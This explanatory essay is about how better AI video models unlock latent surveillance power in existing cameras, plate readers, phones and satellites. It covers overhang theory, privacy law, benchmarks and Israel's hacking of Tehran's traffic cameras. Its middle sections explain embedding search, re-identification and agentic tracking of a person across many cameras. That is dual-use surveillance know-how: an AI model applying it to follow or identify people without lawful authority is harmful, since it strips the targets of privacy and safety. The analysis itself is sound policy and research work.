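# Installed Sensor Networks and the Capabilities They Gain When AI Models Improve

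## What does it mean for a sensor network to hold unused capability?

A security camera above a shopping street records day and night, but in most places nobody watches the footage live. A recorder stores it for days or weeks, then overwrites it. If someone breaks into a shop, a police officer retrieves the files and watches the hours around the break-in. The rest of the footage, which shows thousands of people, whom they walked with and what they carried, is overwritten without anyone having looked at it.

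Now suppose the officer can run the same files through an AI model that searches video. The camera, its position and its picture quality stay the same, but the officer can type a description in ordinary words and get back the moments that match. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount*, a Financial Times report from 2026, lists searches that intelligence officers can run this way: two men handing a bag to each other, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, a vehicle with fresh paint. Older video software came with a few dozen preset searches, for things like faces, guns and number plates, and had no setting for requests like these.

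A sensor network is a set of devices that record the physical world and whose data someone can gather in one place. Cameras, license plate readers, phones and imaging satellites can all form such networks. Someone can search the recordings with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images or video together with text and answers in text. The search can reach back only as far as the retention period, which is how long the owner keeps recordings before deleting them. A latent capability is something the network's data would already allow if someone applied software that was good and cheap enough. Many camera networks had the latent capability to find every freshly painted car in a city for years before any program could do it.

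A latent capability becomes usable without anyone voting on a camera budget or digging up a pavement. A town that bought cameras to combat shoplifting can, after a software update, use them for something its council never discussed. The change may be welcome, since the same search that picks out a protester will also pick out a lost child. Either way, the people who decided to install the cameras could not have known what the equipment would later be able to do.

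### An idea from AI forecasting

Forecasters use the word "overhang" for a stock of one input that cannot be fully used until another arrives. They first applied it to computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the phrase "hardware overhang" in *Hard takeoff*, a 2008 essay about how abruptly machine intelligence might improve. He did not define the phrase, so it is probably a little older. He thought computers had advanced far beyond the theory of how to make them think, so whoever found the right theory could apply it at once to existing machines, and progress would be sudden.

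Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, built an argument on this. They started from a forecast by several well-known AI researchers that processing power beyond that of a human brain will be inexpensive within a few decades, and that software to match will follow within about twenty years. The last step is weak because having cheap hardware does not show researchers how to write the software, so they asked what happens if the software is the hard part. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog account of their talk, sets out two cases. If the software comes early, the first human-level system will need about the biggest computer its makers can afford, leaving no hardware for a second copy, and growth has to wait for new hardware. If it comes late, hardware will already far exceed what one system needs, and its makers can immediately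 run many copies or much faster ones.

The change is therefore sharper the later the software arrives. Sandberg also saw a practical problem with a late breakthrough. It comes after years of disappointing results, when few people expect it, so there is little incentive to build and maintain protections against it.

The research group AI Impacts later gave what has become the usual definition in *Hardware overhang* (2018). An overhang exists when there is already enough hardware to run many powerful systems by the time someone develops the software. If instead the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems stay rare.

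Most of this also applies to cameras and recordings. If good video search had existed when cameras were few, surveillance would have grown only as fast as people bought cameras, and each increase would have been visible in a budget and on a lamp post. Instead the cameras came first, by decades in some cities. Yudkowsky mentions the closest case to sensors in one sentence but doesn't develop it. He describes a "still subtler" overhang in which people fail to make efficient use of the experimental data they have gathered. The unused resource in that case is information, as it is with footage.

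The comparison has weak places, though, and they matter for how much one should expect from it.

The stock of installed sensors changes while AI models improve. Iran put up new cameras to monitor crowds during the protests of December 2025, according to The Irish Times, and procurement records show China investing in new generations of cameras with AI built in. SecurityWorldMarket's summary of a 2026 Omdia report puts the world market for video surveillance at $27 billion in 2025, up 4.3% on the year. (Omdia expects 12.8% growth in 2026, but mainly because components cost more, so that figure is a poor guide to how many cameras are being added.) When a city's surveillance becomes more powerful, some of the gain may therefore come from new equipment rather than better models.

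In the original idea of an overhang, the unused resource was idle computers, so using them cost next to nothing. With video, somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity to run a model over it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from every American camera would cost about $30 billion a year. Processing one afternoon of video from one street would cost very little. The unused capability of a sensor network will therefore probably not come into use all at once, as that of Sandberg's computers might. People with a narrow question and a known place to look will benefit first.

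Unlike an unused computer, an unsearched recording is usually gone within a year because the recorder has written over it. A better model can therefore be applied only to the installed devices and whatever footage their owners have kept, and the retention period determines how much footage that is.

The strongest objection to the idea of unused capability appeared in an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had suggested that a smarter AI could improve quickly by reading what humans have already written, which is another resource that already exists. In *Superintelligence 6*, one of the group's discussions, a participant summed up the objection by asking why any such resources would be left over, since weaker AI should already have been using them. One possible reply is that ability comes in jumps, as a program that cannot read gets nothing from a library,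 but the existence of unused resources does not explain the jump. Camera networks partly support both sides. Plate recognition and face recognition used part of the networks' capability long ago, and what remained was everything that did not fit a preset category. Whether language search opens up that remainder suddenly or gradually depends on the models rather than the number of cameras.

### Five conditions

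A latent capability turns into a real one when five things are in place together:

1. Coverage. Devices must have recorded the right place at the right time, in enough detail for the question.
2. Recordings kept. Somebody must still have the data.
3. Access. The person who wants to search must be able to reach the data, lawfully or otherwise.
4. A model good enough for the task and cheap enough to run on the amount of data involved.
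5. Someone able to act on the result, for instance a patrol that can go to the address.

A sensor network's coverage, access, data retention and AI model cannot substitute for one another, so a great deal of one does not make up for the absence of another. Iran, for example, hacked into security cameras in Israel but got limited use from them because it could not process the continuous stream of images, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. It had coverage and access but lacked the model. Retention can also be the missing part. A shopkeeper's camera may have recorded a kidnapper's car perfectly, but if the recorder keeps footage for three days and the police call on the fifth, the footage is gone before even the best model can search it.

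When a model improves, only the fourth item on the list changes, so the value of the improvement depends on which of the other items someone already has. A police force with wide coverage, a month of recordings, the legal right to look and officers to send gains nearly the whole capability on the day it gets the software, while a private person with the same model and no cameras gains none of it. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, argues more generally that AI gives everybody more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, and that governments start with far more of both.

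The conditions overlap somewhat. A better model can interpret blurrier images, which in effect widens the coverage of old cameras, and a model skilled at hacking might help with access. But the list still helps identify what a particular network lacked and whether software could supply it.

A network's latent capability is available to anyone who can get into the network, not only to its owner. "They're the ones putting the cameras up," a security official from one of the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told the Financial Times, referring to China, and added that there is always a way in. Israel's use of Tehran's traffic cameras in early 2026 made other governments notice this.

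### Protection by cost

Before software could watch video, people had to, and the labor this required protected the public from constant monitoring without any need for a law. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so watching one camera around the clock takes 4.2 employees. The United States had one camera for every 4.6 residents in 2018, according to Security Sales & Integration's *U.S. Security Camera Penetration Rate Rivals China's, Report Says* (2019). Watching all of them would have taken about nine-tenths of the population. Even if each person watched sixteen screens, it would have taken about 18 million people.

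Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, named this sort of protection and developed a theory of it. Building on the work of Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar argues that society restrains behavior through law, markets, social norms and what Surden calls structure, the physical and technical state of the world. Some structure is deliberate, like a fence. Other structure is latent, meaning that it is a by-product of how things happen to be and makes certain conduct impractical on a large scale. Surden's example is the paper court record. Anyone could read it, but finding a stranger's private details meant going to the records office, asking a clerk for bulky files and searching thousands of pages, so hardly anybody did. That protection disappeared when courts put searchable documents on public websites, even though nobody had repealed a law.

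Surden wants lawmakers to treat such a loss like the repeal of a statute. If an effort barrier protected people as a legal right would, then its disappearance takes a right away, and a new law to replace it would continue an old entitlement instead of creating a new one. Surden acknowledges that this argument is partly rhetorical, since defending an existing right is politically easier than winning a new one.

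Surden argues that the lack of a privacy statute does not show that society decided to leave an interest unprotected, because nobody thinks about unwanted conduct while something restrains it. That seems right, but the lack of a statute does not show that society wanted the interest protected either. Residents who accepted a camera in 1998 may have relied on nobody having the time to watch it, or they may have wished that somebody did. The argument from lost protection is strongest where there is evidence of what people thought they were agreeing to, and there is little such evidence for most cameras.

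Surden compares a speed limit with a car whose computer prevents it from going above 100 miles an hour. Drivers cannot exceed the computer's limit, but they can break the legal one and risk a fine, so the law's force depends on how likely they are to be caught and convicted. A cost barrier is more like the computer's limit, so a law passed after the barrier falls will usually protect less well than the barrier did, even if it forbids exactly the same conduct. However, a law can distinguish between uses that a cost barrier blocks alike. The expense of watching video stopped both the stalker and the family looking for a missing grandfather, while a statute can forbid the stalker's use and allow the family's.

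Surden argues that structural barriers tend to lose their power to restrain in a "sudden and discontinuous" way, because they either prevent something or do not. But in the same essay, Surden allows that new technology may wear them down gradually. It is uncertain which pattern applies to cameras. The cost of watching them, once 18 million salaries, falls gradually as models get cheaper, so people with more money can afford it sooner.

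The same idea had appeared in American law two decades earlier, in a dispute over one man's criminal record. Journalists had asked the FBI for the "rap sheets", or lists of arrests and convictions, of the Medico brothers, and sued in 1979 when the bureau withheld some of them. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only Charles Medico was alive. Much of the information in his sheet would have been public already, scattered over police blotters and arrest records. The Court nonetheless sided with the FBI. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gave the case its name, explains the Court's reasoning that information available somewhere can still be "practically obscure". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), the unanimous ruling of March 22, 1989 exempted such sheets from disclosure altogether. In the department's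 summary in *Compiled FOIA Decisions*, the privacy interest attaches to "compiled, computerized information located in a single clearinghouse".

The US Supreme Court accepted, well before anyone could search video, that gathering scattered public facts in one place changes their nature. But the holding only interprets the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what agencies must release to the public. The FBI kept its compilation and could go on using it. Practical obscurity in this form shields a person from reporters and neighbors, but it does not limit an agency that compiles the records for its own purposes.

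Nick Bostrom used the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for the danger of an unused surveillance system. He considered whether states might need very intensive surveillance if some future invention let individuals cause mass destruction, and whether they could build the system beforehand and leave it mostly unused. He argued that even a system on standby is risky, because someone its builders never had in mind may activate it. The image predates him. EFF (2012), the digital rights group, quotes a former National Security Agency official who told *Wired* magazine, in connection with a $2 billion data center the agency was building in Utah, that the United States was close to "a turnkey totalitarian state".

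In both versions somebody builds the machine on purpose, whereas nobody sets out to build a sensor overhang. Shops, city councils, motorists' associations and phone buyers each install a small piece for their own reasons, and the model that would join the pieces comes from companies that may have had no interest in surveillance. Patel, who writes of "the overhangs of tyranny", goes too far in concluding that once the technical capacity exists, only a political expectation protects the public from an authoritarian surveillance state. Under the five conditions, deletion dates and scattered ownership are also obstacles, though whether they hold up depends a good deal on what is installed.

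### What is already in place

Nearly every figure in circulation for security cameras comes from one firm, IHS Markit. Its *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019) builds on the yearly camera shipments the firm had tracked since 2004. Trade outlets repeated its results, including Biometric Update in *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021* and TelecomTV in *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China's*. The figure for American plate readers comes from the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization, and covers only one company, Flock Safety. The satellite figure comes from an operator, Planet, in *One more way AI can help us*, and the phone figure comes from the GSMA, the trade body of the mobile networks.

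| Network | Number | Who counted, and when | How long data is kept | Central reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security cameras, world | 770 million; forecast of 1 billion for 2021 | IHS Markit, 2019, in Biometric Update | Each owner decides, often by the size of the disk | None |
| Security cameras, China | 349 million | IHS Markit, for 2018, in TelecomTV | Varies | Partial, through government projects |
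| Security cameras, United States | 70 million | IHS Markit, for 2018, in Biometric Update | Each owner decides | Mostly none |
| Moscow's city cameras | Nearly 300,000 | The Irish Times, 2026 | The authorities decide | Yes |
| Flock plate readers, United States | More than 120,000 | ACLU, August 2026 | One week by default, formerly one month; agencies can choose longer | Yes, one nationwide database |
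| Smartphones, world | About 4.3 billion owners | GSMA, 2023 | Operators, app makers and data brokers each decide | Company by company |
| Planet's imaging satellites | About 200 | Planet, early 2023 | Archive going back six years at that point | Yes, one company |

Two figures circulate for the number of cameras in the United States, 70 million and 100 million. Patel gives the larger one without a source, and it does not appear to come from a separate count. IHS Markit put the number at 70 million for 2018 and forecast 85 million for 2021, an increase of 5 million a year. Extending that trend gives 100 million in 2024, so the two figures may well come from the same series at different dates. If so, Patel's agreement with the trend does not confirm anything, since the 2021 figure was itself a forecast made before the pandemic.

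The series is also less reliable than its precision suggests. A count based on shipments has to assume how long cameras stay in use. IPVM's *IHS Reports 245 Million Security Cameras Are Installed Worldwide* describes an earlier edition that put 65% of the world's cameras, or roughly 160 million, in Asia. The 2019 edition puts 210 million in China alone in 2015. Either installations in China grew extraordinarily fast in between or the analysts changed their method. The order of magnitude is probably right, but more precise figures aren't reliable.

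Who controls the cameras matters more than how many there are. The United States has almost as many cameras per person as China, with one for every 4.6 people. Moscow's city system has 300,000 cameras for some 13 million people, or about one for every 43, though this comparison somewhat overstates the gap because the Moscow figure leaves out private cameras. But retail and commercial owners hold the largest shares of American cameras, Security Sales & Integration reports. A detective who wants the footage from one shopping street may have to visit fifteen businesses, each with its own recorder and deletion schedule. In Moscow, the authorities already run the network, so it has more latent capability for a government seeking a new power over a whole city, even though it is smaller.

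Old equipment leaves footage even more scattered. In that earlier IHS edition, about 78% of cameras worldwide were analog or similar, and only about 20% were network cameras, which send their pictures over a computer network. An analog camera typically feeds a recorder on the premises, so a remote model can search the footage only after someone connects that recorder or copies the files. As owners replace old cameras with connected ones, the installed stock becomes much easier to reach, but the number of cameras stays the same, so totals don't show the change.

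License plate readers are at the other end of the range. There are fewer than two of them for every thousand American security cameras, and each does little more than photograph passing vehicles. They matter because their data is uniform and stored in a database that police departments across the country can search. The company says that about 90% of searches already fell within a week of the recording, and it gave this as a reason for shortening its default retention period. Old data gains value from new software in the other 10% of searches, and the shorter default limits those searches less than it seems to, because agencies can ask for longer periods. The ACLU recommends a retention period of 48 hours.

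Phones reach further than any of these, because people carry them into places where no one has installed a camera. Phone networks cover their users' lives almost completely, recording them as a side effect of providing service. The records are hard to access because different companies hold them. The mobile operator knows which masts a phone connected to, an app maker may hold more precise locations for its own users, and brokers buy and combine some of this data. A full record of a person's movements over a month may exist, but spread over a dozen companies, each with its own rules about what it keeps and who can access it.

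Satellites are the clearest example of an overhang. In early 2023, Planet's fleet was sending down about 30 terabytes of data a day, including close to 4 million images. At ten seconds per image, reviewing one day's images would take some 11,000 hours, or about 1,400 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Planet calls satellite data perhaps one of the most underutilized datasets in the world. It has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the data, but its figures support the claim. Most of its images have a resolution of around three meters per pixel and show ships, roads and buildings but not people, so the latent capability concerns the activities of states, companies and armies more than those of individuals. Planet also keeps its old images because customers pay for them, whereas camera footage is lost over time. By early 2023 it held more than 2,000 images for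 the average point on land and was adding over 300 a year.

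## What can newer models get out of the same footage?

Video software has developed in stages, and each stage let operators ask a new kind of question about a recording. Later stages did not always need better cameras. Searching for a man with a ladder takes newer software than matching a face, but it works on a worse picture, which is one reason newer software can add so much to old cameras.

### Motion and fixed categories

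Motion detection hardly needs AI. A program compares each frame with the one before it, pixel by pixel, and marks the time when enough pixels have changed. A guard can then skip the hours when nothing happened. The camera has to stay still, but almost any picture quality is good enough. Rain and headlights trigger the program as easily as a burglar does.

Object detection let operators search footage by type of object. Developers trained a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures of people, cars and bags until it could draw a box around each such object in a new frame. An operator could then ask for every car that passed between two and four in the morning, as long as the camera was close enough for cars to be recognizable. But a detector finds only the categories it was trained on, so anyone who wants to find ladders has to collect pictures of ladders and train it again. Stanley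 (2025) adds in an ACLU article, *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, that these products often performed poorly even on the objects they covered.

### Faces and plates

Developers cannot train a network in advance on everybody it will meet, so they cannot treat each person as a category. Instead, they train it to turn any picture of a face into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of two people give different ones. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes the steps as the US standards institute NIST tests them. The software finds the face, aligns it, computes the embedding and compares it with a stored one to get a similarity score. The system's owner sets the threshold above which a pair counts as the same person. An operator could use this to find where else in the footage a particular man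 appears or, given a gallery of known faces, to identify him.

License plates are simpler to match because each carries its own identifier. The software finds the plate, reads the characters, and treats two sightings as a match when the characters agree. The image has to be sharp enough for the software to tell a B from an 8 on a moving car. Ordinary street cameras often don't produce images that sharp, so there is a market for dedicated plate readers and for search products built on their data.

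Grother's example of two photographs of John Lennon, taken some five years apart, shows how much the result depends on software. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

*NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the miss rates of the best face recognition software of 2024 and the best of 2015 on the same sets of recordings. The miss rate is the share of people in the gallery whom the software failed to identify when they appeared on camera. The 2015 figures serve only as the baseline.

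| Scene | Faces in the gallery | False matches allowed over the whole test | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | under 0.5% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | under 0.5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| TV and press footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

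The miss rate on the public-space set, which included footage from old cameras, fell from one in four to one in a hundred without any cameras being replaced. This is one of the cleanest available measurements of latent capability, but the results are still more favorable than a city would get. The people on camera were mostly volunteers, the largest gallery held 48,000 faces, and each figure comes from the algorithm that did best on that scene, which a buyer would not have known beforehand.

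Newer models can improve only slightly on good photographs. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that the best miss rate in a search among 12 million police portraits was 0.12% in 2023. The same outlet's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* puts it at 0.07% in 2025. The French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in all of NIST's police-portrait searches.

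Face recognition software is still improving fastest on bad photographs. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk for the vendor ROC, reported that errors fell over three years by a factor of about 1.5 for visa photos checked against border photos, and by a factor of more than three for faces turned over 45 degrees from the camera. Another vendor, Paravision, cites NIST scores in which its miss rate on full-profile photographs fell from 43% to 14% between two generations of its software, while its visa-to-border rate fell only from 0.26% to 0.22%. A camera on a lamp post rarely captures a face head-on, so these gains help surveillance more than passport control.

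The camera still limits what newer models can do. Face recognition works within a range of conditions that Grother calls its "capture envelope", which covers head angle, light, blur, resolution and anything hiding the face. In NIST's tests with cooperative volunteers and a long lens, recognition worked at 300 meters even through turbulent air, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 meters. At very low resolution, such as 32 by 24 pixels, a face can get a high similarity score with a stranger's, so running modern software on the worst old footage may produce wrong names rather than no match.

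### Sentences and pictures as vectors

To find a ladder without first training on ladders, a program has to compare a sentence with a picture directly. The usual method trains two networks together, one for images and one for text, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Both produce embeddings of the same length, and training pushes each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. OpenAI's CLIP made the approach popular in 2021, and most methods of finding a person from a written description now build on it, according to *ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026).

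Real embeddings have several hundred numbers, and no single number stands for a concept like "ladder", but three numbers are enough to show the principle. Suppose the text network turns "a person carrying a ladder" into (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the image network has already processed three frames.

| Frame | Embedding | Similarity to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A man with a ladder on his shoulder | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
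| A woman with an umbrella | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 |
| An empty street at night | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 |

The program computes the similarity by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For the man with the ladder, that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. All four vectors have length 1, so the sum is the cosine of the angle between the two being compared, and 1 would mean that they point the same way. The program sorts the frames by this number and shows the operator those with the highest values.

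Running the image network takes the most computation, but it happens only once per frame. At one frame per second, a camera produces 86,400 embeddings a day, which take up about 177 megabytes at 512 numbers each. A hundred cameras produce 259 million embeddings in a month. Each later search requires one run of the text network and many multiplications, which a single server can handle. The operator can index the footage before knowing what anyone will search for.

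Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so an owner who wants to benefit from a better model has to keep the original video and process it again. But embeddings are so small that an owner could delete the video after thirty days and keep the index for years. A retention rule that covers only recordings would not apply to the index.

Enlarging the archive makes such a search only slightly less accurate. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) describe a tool that lets British police photograph a seized knife and find it in a catalogue by comparing embeddings. They scored it by mean average precision, which is 100% when every correct picture ranks above every wrong one. Adding about 125,000 irrelevant images lowered the score from 86.5% to 85.7% on moderately difficult photographs. Switching to hard photographs, with odd angles, clutter and bad light, lowered it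 by 21 points. NIST found the same pattern in face recognition in 2014, when a gallery ten times larger multiplied misses by only about 1.2, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 30% more accurate now than in 2010*.

Re-identification also uses embeddings. Developers train the network to give similar embeddings to pictures of one person from different cameras, so an operator can start from a single sighting and search for the others. The face doesn't have to be visible, since the method relies mostly on clothing and build, but it works less well when people change clothes. Stanley's example of a description search, for a man in a purple shirt with a violin case, only requires footage that shows colors and shapes, and one frame every few seconds is enough.

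A single frame cannot show whether a van is arriving or leaving, however good the picture. *SOVABench* (2026), a test of searching surveillance video for vehicle actions, found that even models given several frames commonly recognized an action but got its direction in time backwards, though they did far better than chance. Large commercial models did not reliably beat free ones.

### Describing events

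A vision-language model can answer questions about frames as well as rank them. An image network turns the frames into vectors, and a language model processes these along with the words of the question and writes an answer. Because the language model has learned general knowledge from text, it can handle things nobody trained it to recognize. Stanley suggests that such a model might find a zebra without having been trained on a picture of one, by using the fact that zebras look like striped horses.

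An operator can now ask what people did to each other. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a European official whose country uses such tools in its cities: "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". For this, the camera must record often enough to catch a handover that takes a second, and from an angle that shows hands. The model also has to run again for each new question, which by Stanley's estimate cost roughly ten cents per hour of video in early 2025. It therefore makes sense to use embeddings to pick out the likely clips and have the larger model check only those.

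Measured results are uneven. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether frames from 950 crime videos showed the crime in question. They sampled the videos, about 34 hours in all, at one frame per second and checked 5,909 of the frames by hand. The most selective model, Qwen2.5-VL, flagged 25% of the frames that showed the crime and 6% of those that did not. InstructBLIP flagged 95% and 82%, so an alert from it is almost no evidence of a crime. Qwen2.5-VL processed the footage in about 15% of its playing time. It flagged at least one frame in 87% of the videos of fights but in only 23% of the videos of shootings, perhaps because a still frame of a shooting often looks like a person standing with an arm out.

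All four are small models released between 2023 and early 2025. They are examples of what a buyer could run cheaply on their own machine, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable.

Mustafa and Husain used newer models and gave them sound as well as pictures. They tested the models on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras, totaling 118 minutes. The models had to list events such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of real events found. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61 out of 100, and the researchers' own combination of models scored 63. Depending on the system, between 14% and 30% of reported events had no support in the recording. The best system scored 68 on clips under two minutes and 53 on those over five. It scored 50 on recordings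 dominated by shouting or crowd noise, but there were only three of those.

Some apparent limits of a model come from how little it is asked to do. In *BodyCam-VQA*, Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026) cut Chicago police video into 359 one-minute clips and had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe them. One pass captured 51% of the important events. They then had the system write specific questions based on its first summary, such as how long the struggle lasted and whether other officers were present, and put them to the same model with the same clip. The combined description captured 62%. The share of accurate statements also rose slightly, from 86% to 89% by human count, though mistakes such as the wrong number of officers remained.

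When models fail, it is often because they didn't use the footage. *Video-Index* (2026) traced wrong answers across many video tests. On 30 of the 35 tests with a detailed breakdown, the largest cause was language habit, meaning the model gave the answer that usually goes with such a question. This is especially bad for investigators, who tend to look for something unusual.

Models are also poor at reporting that an event did not happen. *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on heat-camera video for robots that work around people. The model named 52% of actions correctly overall but only 17% of coughs, sneezes and yawns. It could decline to choose an answer, but when none of the listed answers was right, it did so only 6% of the time. A detective who asks which of four men hit the victim may therefore get a name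 when none of them did. *CCTVBench* (2026) tests traffic-camera software for this weakness by pairing videos that contain an event with videos that don't, and it counts invented events and contradictory answers separately from missed events.

Time is the other persistent difficulty. In *Tracking the Truth* (2026), 28% of the intermediate errors behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers concerned the order of events. In another 39%, the model assigned the wrong state to an object, and 33% involved an object that was not there.

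### Chaining queries across cameras

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses a query, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next. An operator can give it a task that no single search covers. For example, suppose a witness saw a man in a warehouse, and a few minutes later someone of the same description was on the second floor of another building. The operator can ask the agent to work out which of several hundred people the man was.

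Kim and colleagues built a test from such tasks, using footage of 1,273 people from 16 synchronized cameras in a factory and on a university campus. The agent questions a simulated witness about clothing and place. It also has a map of which cameras overlap and how long people have taken to walk from one to another. It can use the map to rule out anyone who would have had to reach the second camera before leaving the first, or who took longer than anyone on record. In one task, one such check ruled out 16 of 19 candidates.

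GPT-5.2 picked the right person in 88% of the tasks with two timed sightings. GPT-4o, a much older model, managed 81%, but only 31% without the timing tool and 11% without any tools. Most of GPT-4o's accuracy therefore came from clocks and camera positions, which a better picture would not have replaced. A city whose camera clocks disagree by several minutes loses much of this accuracy, and could recover it by setting the clocks.

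The scores overstate how well the method would work on raw video, because the test excluded errors in interpreting it. The agent searched a table of clothing and other features that people had annotated, and the walking times came from verified tracks. Kim and colleagues also note that nobody has tried the method on a city-sized network. *AgentVidBench* (2026), in which agents answer multi-step questions from the video itself, found that agents accept evidence without checking it and stop searching before they have covered the whole period. Both problems would hurt an investigation. Models without tools made 47 claims per 100 questions that the video did not support.

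### Ten sightings in a row

Suppose that software can follow a woman across town only if it identifies her correctly at each of the ten cameras on her route. If it has probability *p* of being right at each camera, and an error at one doesn't change the chance of an error at the next, its chance of following her all the way is *p*¹⁰. That is 11% when *p* is 0.80, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99.

Users would not notice the earlier progress, because raising each camera's identification rate from 0.50 to 0.65 raises the chance of a complete route across ten cameras only from 0.1% to 1.3%. The same 15-point gain from 0.80 to 0.95 raises it from 11% to 60%, so a tool that usually fails becomes one that usually works. In NIST's results, the share of people the software identified on the concourse rose from 65% to 95% between 2015 and 2024. If each of the ten cameras performed like that, complete routes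 would go from about 1% to 60%. With the public-space figures, they would go from 5% to 90%. Someone who tried the software in 2015 and not again until 2024 would report a breakthrough, even if it had improved by a similar amount every year.

Real errors are not independent, however, and their effect depends on where they cluster. If they cluster on particular people, the simple formula underestimates the average share of complete routes. Say the software identifies nine people in ten with probability 0.99 at every camera and the tenth, who wears a hood, with probability 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but 81% of routes are complete instead of 60%, although the person in the hood has almost no chance of being followed to the end. If the errors cluster on cameras, the formula overestimates the share of complete routes. With nine good cameras at 0.99 and one badly lit one at 0.59, the average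 is again 0.95, but everybody has to pass the bad camera and only 54% of routes are complete.

The crime videos of Cavasin and colleagues provide good evidence that misses cluster in certain videos. In the videos they inspected by hand, about 36 frames per video showed the crime. If Qwen2.5-VL had had an independent 25% chance of catching each of those frames, it would have flagged practically every video, but it flagged 67%. Some scenes were hard in every frame. In face recognition, the remaining errors that Grother lists come from very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries, and several of these causes persist when a person moves from one camera to the next.

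Adding a second model as a check helps less than one would hope, because models often fail for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures from 24 models on visual reasoning tasks by cause. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. In video, the most common cause was missing the one detail that decided the answer.

The formula also assumes that one error ends the pursuit, but an agent that can pick up the trail at a later camera can recover from some errors. If eight correct sightings out of ten are enough, and errors are independent, the chance of success is 17% at *p* = 0.60, 68% at 0.80 and 99% at 0.95. The chance of success still jumps, but with weaker software. Travel times between cameras help the agent pick up the trail again because they narrow down who could plausibly appear next.

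The type of error also matters. A missed sighting leaves a gap that the operator can see and try to fill, but a false match makes the search follow a stranger, and the operator ends up with a complete and plausible route that partly belongs to someone else.

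## What changed when hacked traffic cameras could be searched by AI?

Tehran is the best-known case of tracking people across a whole city through cameras already on the street. Israel watched the bodyguards of Iran's leaders through the city's traffic cameras, and on February 28, 2026, its air force killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of a joint war with the United States. The Israeli business site CTech credits AI in the headline *How Israel’s AI surveillance breakthrough in Iran is reshaping global intelligence*. Israel has published none of the intelligence, so the evidence is what officials, most of them anonymous, have told reporters. Their accounts largely agree about the cameras but differ on how much AI contributed.

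### From the first leaks to the strike

Iran put up the cameras to watch its own people. It installed tens of thousands of them in Tehran after successive waves of protest, according to *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, an Associated Press report (Kang and Mednick, 2026). In the subway, the authorities use face recognition to identify women who don't wear the mandatory headscarf.

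Outsiders repeatedly hacked Iranian camera systems. In 2021 an Iranian exile group leaked footage of abuses at Tehran's Evin prison. In 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city and published gigabytes of footage and internal data. Israel was secretly collecting data on a larger scale. Officials interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) dated the effort to an exchange of cyberattacks about five years earlier. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, then targeted phone calls, traffic cameras and the databases of Iran's security forces.

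Iranians began to openly discuss Israel's collection of traffic camera footage after the twelve-day war of June 2025. On June 16, Israeli jets dropped six bombs on a bunker in western Tehran where the Supreme National Security Council was meeting. Everyone inside survived, though President Masoud Pezeshkian injured his leg. On September 30, the lawmaker Mahmoud Nabavian said Israel had found the meeting through the city's cameras, according to Iran International's *Israel can monitor every single move in Iran using traffic cameras* (2025). Kang and Mednick report that an Israeli documentary also credited the cameras.

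A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, had already given a different explanation. It reported that the people at the meeting had left their phones behind but a guard had brought one, which Israel tracked. The reporters interviewed seven Iranian and nine Israeli insiders, whereas Nabavian offered no technical detail, so the phone is the better-supported explanation. Cameras may still have helped, since the officials arrived in separate cars. According to Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025), Tehran city councillor Mehdi Abbasi implicitly confirmed in November that camera images had gone abroad, though he did not name Israel.

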